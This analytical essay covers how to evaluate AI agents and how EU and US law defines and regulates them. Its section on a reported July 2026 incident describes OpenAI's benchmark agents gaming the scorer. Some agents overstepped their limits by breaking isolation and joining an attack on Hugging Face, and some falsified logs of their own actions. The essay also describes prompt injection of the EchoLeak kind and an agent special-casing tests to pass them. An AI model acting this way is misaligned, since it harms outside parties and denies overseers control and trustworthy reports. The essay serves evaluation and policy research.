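Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, distinguish static systems from behavioural ones. A spam filter is static because it maps one input to one output and a person decides what to do with that output. A behavioural system takes a series of actions, and the result of one can influence the next. Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should test behavioural systems much as biologists study animals, by watching them, changing their surroundings and working out which strategy would explain what they do.

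Their main reason is that agents can behave differently and still produce the same result. One of their examples, a repair to a program, applies well to the library's due dates. An agent could correct the rule for adding a month, or it could add special cases for the two loans in the test. Both repairs would pass, but testing a loan that starts on 31 March would show which one the agent had made.

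Cherep and colleagues also put this formally. Let M(π) be the score of an agent with policy π, and φ(π) some property that people care about, such as whether its repairs are general. The score doesn't identify the property if there are two policies with

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

A behavioural test adds a measurement B, taken from the record of the agent's actions, that differs whenever φ differs. A complete log of every run would meet this definition for anything visible in the log, so the hard part is finding a B short enough to use. For repairs, one suggestion is to measure the size of the edit or the complexity of the new code. For a customer-service agent, one could vary the difficulty of the complaint and count the messages before the agent offers a refund. If the count never changes, the agent probably isn't responding to the complaint.

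Scores also may not show whether a system uses feedback. Cherep and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Raffin and colleagues, in which a simple open-loop rhythm, which used no sensors, made simulated robots walk about as well as trained policies did on the usual benchmarks. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the trained policies got much worse while the rhythm kept working, a difference that the original scores didn't show.

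Cherep and colleagues conclude that the unit to evaluate is the "agent-in-environment". I think that's right for questions about conduct, but it makes testing open-ended, because a tester can't list every environment an agent will meet. The methods are also young, and Cherep and colleagues mostly offer a research programme with a few case studies. In one, they altered shopping websites before an agent saw them and found that its choices were far more sensitive to prices, ratings and nudges than those of human shoppers.

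### Abilities that come from interaction

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, make a stronger claim. They think that testing models in isolation underestimates what agents can do as well as missing how they do it. Their argument starts from a definition of "functional agency", which adapts the causal definition by Kenton and colleagues and has three conditions:

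- Action generation: the system can use information from its environment to produce actions that serve an objective.
- Outcome model: it can represent how actions relate to outcomes.
- Adaptation: when that relation changes, it can change its behaviour so as to keep up or improve its performance.

Each condition comes in degrees. Here is how Miehling and colleagues grade some familiar cases:

| | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
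|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reacts to the latest reading | None | None |
| Language model | Uses the session so far | Correlations between prompts and replies | Adjusts to its context |
| Self-driving car | Uses an estimate of its own and the road's state | Effects of steering and braking | Adjusts to conditions |
| Person | Uses flexible knowledge and beliefs | Imagined alternatives | Reflects on how to learn |

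The thermostat doesn't qualify, because its rule never adapts. The second row seems to be about a chatbot rather than a bare model, because a bare model doesn't keep a session.

Miehling and colleagues argue that a system can have more functional agency than any of its parts. One way is by being better able to identify causes. Suppose the library's program fails more often on days with many loans. A model that only reads the logs can detect this correlation. An agent that can add 500 fake loans to a test copy can find out whether the number of loans causes the failures, even if its model is no better at reasoning.

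Much of their support for such routes comes from research on children and brains, and they say none of this happens automatically. They also wrote in March 2025 that language models lack true causal reasoning, but they based that claim on studies of older models, so I wouldn't rely on it now.

Their point about subgoals needs fewer assumptions. Even if two agents each choose only how to reach the goals they are given, the first can give the second a task, and the second then has a goal that no person wrote. As the chain of such tasks gets longer, the original instruction constrains the last task less.

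### From bad text to bad actions

The same weakness in a model can also matter more once the model has tools. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens when a chatbot and an agent read a document with hidden instructions in it. The chatbot may write something misleading, while the agent may run a program, send private data to a stranger or do something else that can't be undone. The survey cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

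The model itself doesn't necessarily behave worse as an agent, since the same probabilities could produce a mistaken reply or a mistaken deletion. To find out whether the probabilities change too, a tester would have to give the same model the same harmful requests, first in a chat and then with working tools in a sealed copy of the environment, and compare how often it refuses. In the chat, writing "I can't help with that" counts as a refusal, but with tools the tester would also have to check that the files are unchanged.

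### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

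OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, agents noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one started a message board there. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

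Most of this effort went into fooling the program that scored the benchmark. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents were trying to get around this check, which, as far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built.

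The record supports what Miehling and colleagues predicted about subgoals. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of them. Of 30 runs that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. METR also reports that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own scores at risk. The record gives less support to the rest of the 2025 argument, because the group's advantage came from dividing up work and sharing results, which doesn't require any new kind of reasoning.

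Tests of single model calls would not have shown this behaviour, because it depended on contexts that earlier actions had produced. A single call includes no other agent to answer a message and no store to keep the message in, and it gives the model no chance to try again after nine failures.

One reasonable objection is that every step in the attack was an output that some model produced for some context. A tester could take the text that one agent received just before it joined the attack, give it to the model repeatedly, and count how often the next output joins the attack. That would be a good test, and transcripts like the ones METR studied make it possible. But the tester needs the context first, and before July would have had to invent days of messages between agents about a scorer.

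Testing one complete agent at a time would probably have missed the message board too. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 starts a board, and that others tend to join once there is one. The chance that 100 separate trials include no such agent is about 99% (0.9999¹⁰⁰). If 20,000 agents share a store, the chance that at least one of them starts a board is about 86%. The system that needed testing was therefore all the agents together with the store they shared.

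METR acknowledges that a small part of the activity is missing from its data. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text mentions.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. A behavioural test that relies on an agent's log therefore needs a log that the agent can't alter.

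I think both the model and the system failed here. The isolation didn't work and some of the tasks were broken, and better software could fix both problems without changing the weights. But METR also quotes agents that joined the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. Fixing the package store wouldn't remove that tendency, which could reappear in another harness.

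### Two definitions in European law

The European Union's AI Act puts some duties on providers of AI systems and others on providers of general-purpose AI models. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition of an AI system into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, works with some degree of autonomy, may keep learning after its release and has explicit or implicit objectives. It infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment.

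This definition doesn't require a feedback loop. The system's outputs must be able to influence something, but the system doesn't have to observe their effects. The guidelines also require little autonomy. A system that needs someone to type in its input is autonomous enough, as long as nobody specified the exact output. Inference is the element that excludes ordinary software, because the Act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

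Under the EU AI Act, a model by itself isn't an AI system. According to recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is an essential part of a system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* notes that the Act has no general definition of an AI model. The Act does define general-purpose models, which, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

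The legal and engineering definitions therefore sort the same things differently:

| | Agent in the engineering sense | AI system under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Heater with a thermostat | Yes, if holding 20 degrees is a task | Almost certainly not, since people wrote its whole rule |
| Trained model alone | No | No |
| Spam filter that learned from examples | No | Yes |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes |

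The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

The EU's AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will typically be an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems then both apply. The Commission's description of an agent is close to the engineering one. An agent must process input from its environment and take actions that may affect that environment, but the Commission doesn't say that the effects must return as new input.

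Among the rules that apply to the system, the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that deal with people or generate content, and the rules for high-risk systems will follow in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had classed agents mainly as systems, and that the AI Office was still assessing their risks.

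The distinction also affects which regulator is responsible. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises a system under the transparency rules and the bans if the same company provides both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most other systems. If OpenAI sells a coding agent that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a small firm builds a similar agent on the same model, a national authority would normally supervise the agent and the AI Office the model. The two regulators would then need to share information about any incident that the agent and the model caused together.

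### American wording and loose labels

NIST (2026), the US national standards institute, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools" for a range of discretionary actions. This is close to the formula Agent = Model + Harness. NIST's description excludes a bare model and probably a fixed pipeline, which has no discretion. It seems to include the system that writes twelve commands and runs them without checking the results, because it doesn't mention feedback.

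NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* uses a shorter phrase, "AI agents capable of autonomous actions". That is fine for an announcement, but a standard would need the longer version, because "autonomous actions" also describes a heater running without supervision.

Sellers don't have to use either version. The European Commission notes that people apply "AI agent" colloquially to different kinds of artefacts, and some of them would fail every strict definition. Suppose a library buys an "agent" for overdue books that really follows a fixed sequence: find the late loans, have a model write a letter, send it. The library may pay extra for a product that can make decisions when this one can't. Its staff may also expect it to detect undelivered letters, so nobody will check for them.

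The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A buyer may think it's enough to check a few answers from a product called an "assistant", even though the product can change members' records and choose its own next steps. To avoid this, buyers can ask what the product can change without approval, and feed it a false result, such as a report of a failed delivery, to see whether it does anything different. Under the AI Act, at least, what a maker calls its product doesn't add or remove any legal duties.

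### Why the model's developer needs duties too

If the running system is what acts, one could argue for regulating only systems, and some legal cases fit that view. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese dispute over the chat application AlienChat, in which a court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the underlying model, because it found that components they had added had drawn out the obscene material.

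In an Italian case, by contrast, changing the service may not have fixed a problem in the model. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly because of how OpenAI had collected and processed the personal data used to train its model, GPT-3.5. ChatGPT returned after OpenAI added more disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the personal data may already have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service couldn't affect it. Any other product built on GPT-3.5 would have had the same problem, whatever its interface disclosed.

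The basic argument for placing duties on the model's developer is that one model can go into thousands of systems. The developer can test the model before those systems exist and retrain it if something is wrong, while a firm that rents access to it can usually do neither.

Such duties work only if people can tell where the model ends. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of a model. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a firm changes the model if it retrains the weights, but only the system if it rewrites the standing instructions. People can use this distinction to work out who changed what, but not who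 should have foreseen the result.

A duty on a model's developer can include testing the model as part of a running system. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than a set amount of computation and others that the Commission designates. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive for designation, and that providers must consider agentic use when they manage risks. Since August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand access to models for evaluation and to require corrections, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An evaluator with access to the model could put it in a harness, give it tools and run many copies at once.

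Testing a system before release protects the public only if the test environment is secure. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, and one of the models involved was internal to OpenAI. The choice of harness also matters. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games differed so much between harnesses that we could infer little from a reassuring result in a weak harness about what the model could do in a better one. When testing for dangerous abilities, a developer should probably use the strongest harness it can build.

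Even then, the customer has to test the finished agent with its own data and permissions, because the developer can't know, for example, that a library has allowed its agent to delete members' records. But the library can't retrain the model itself.
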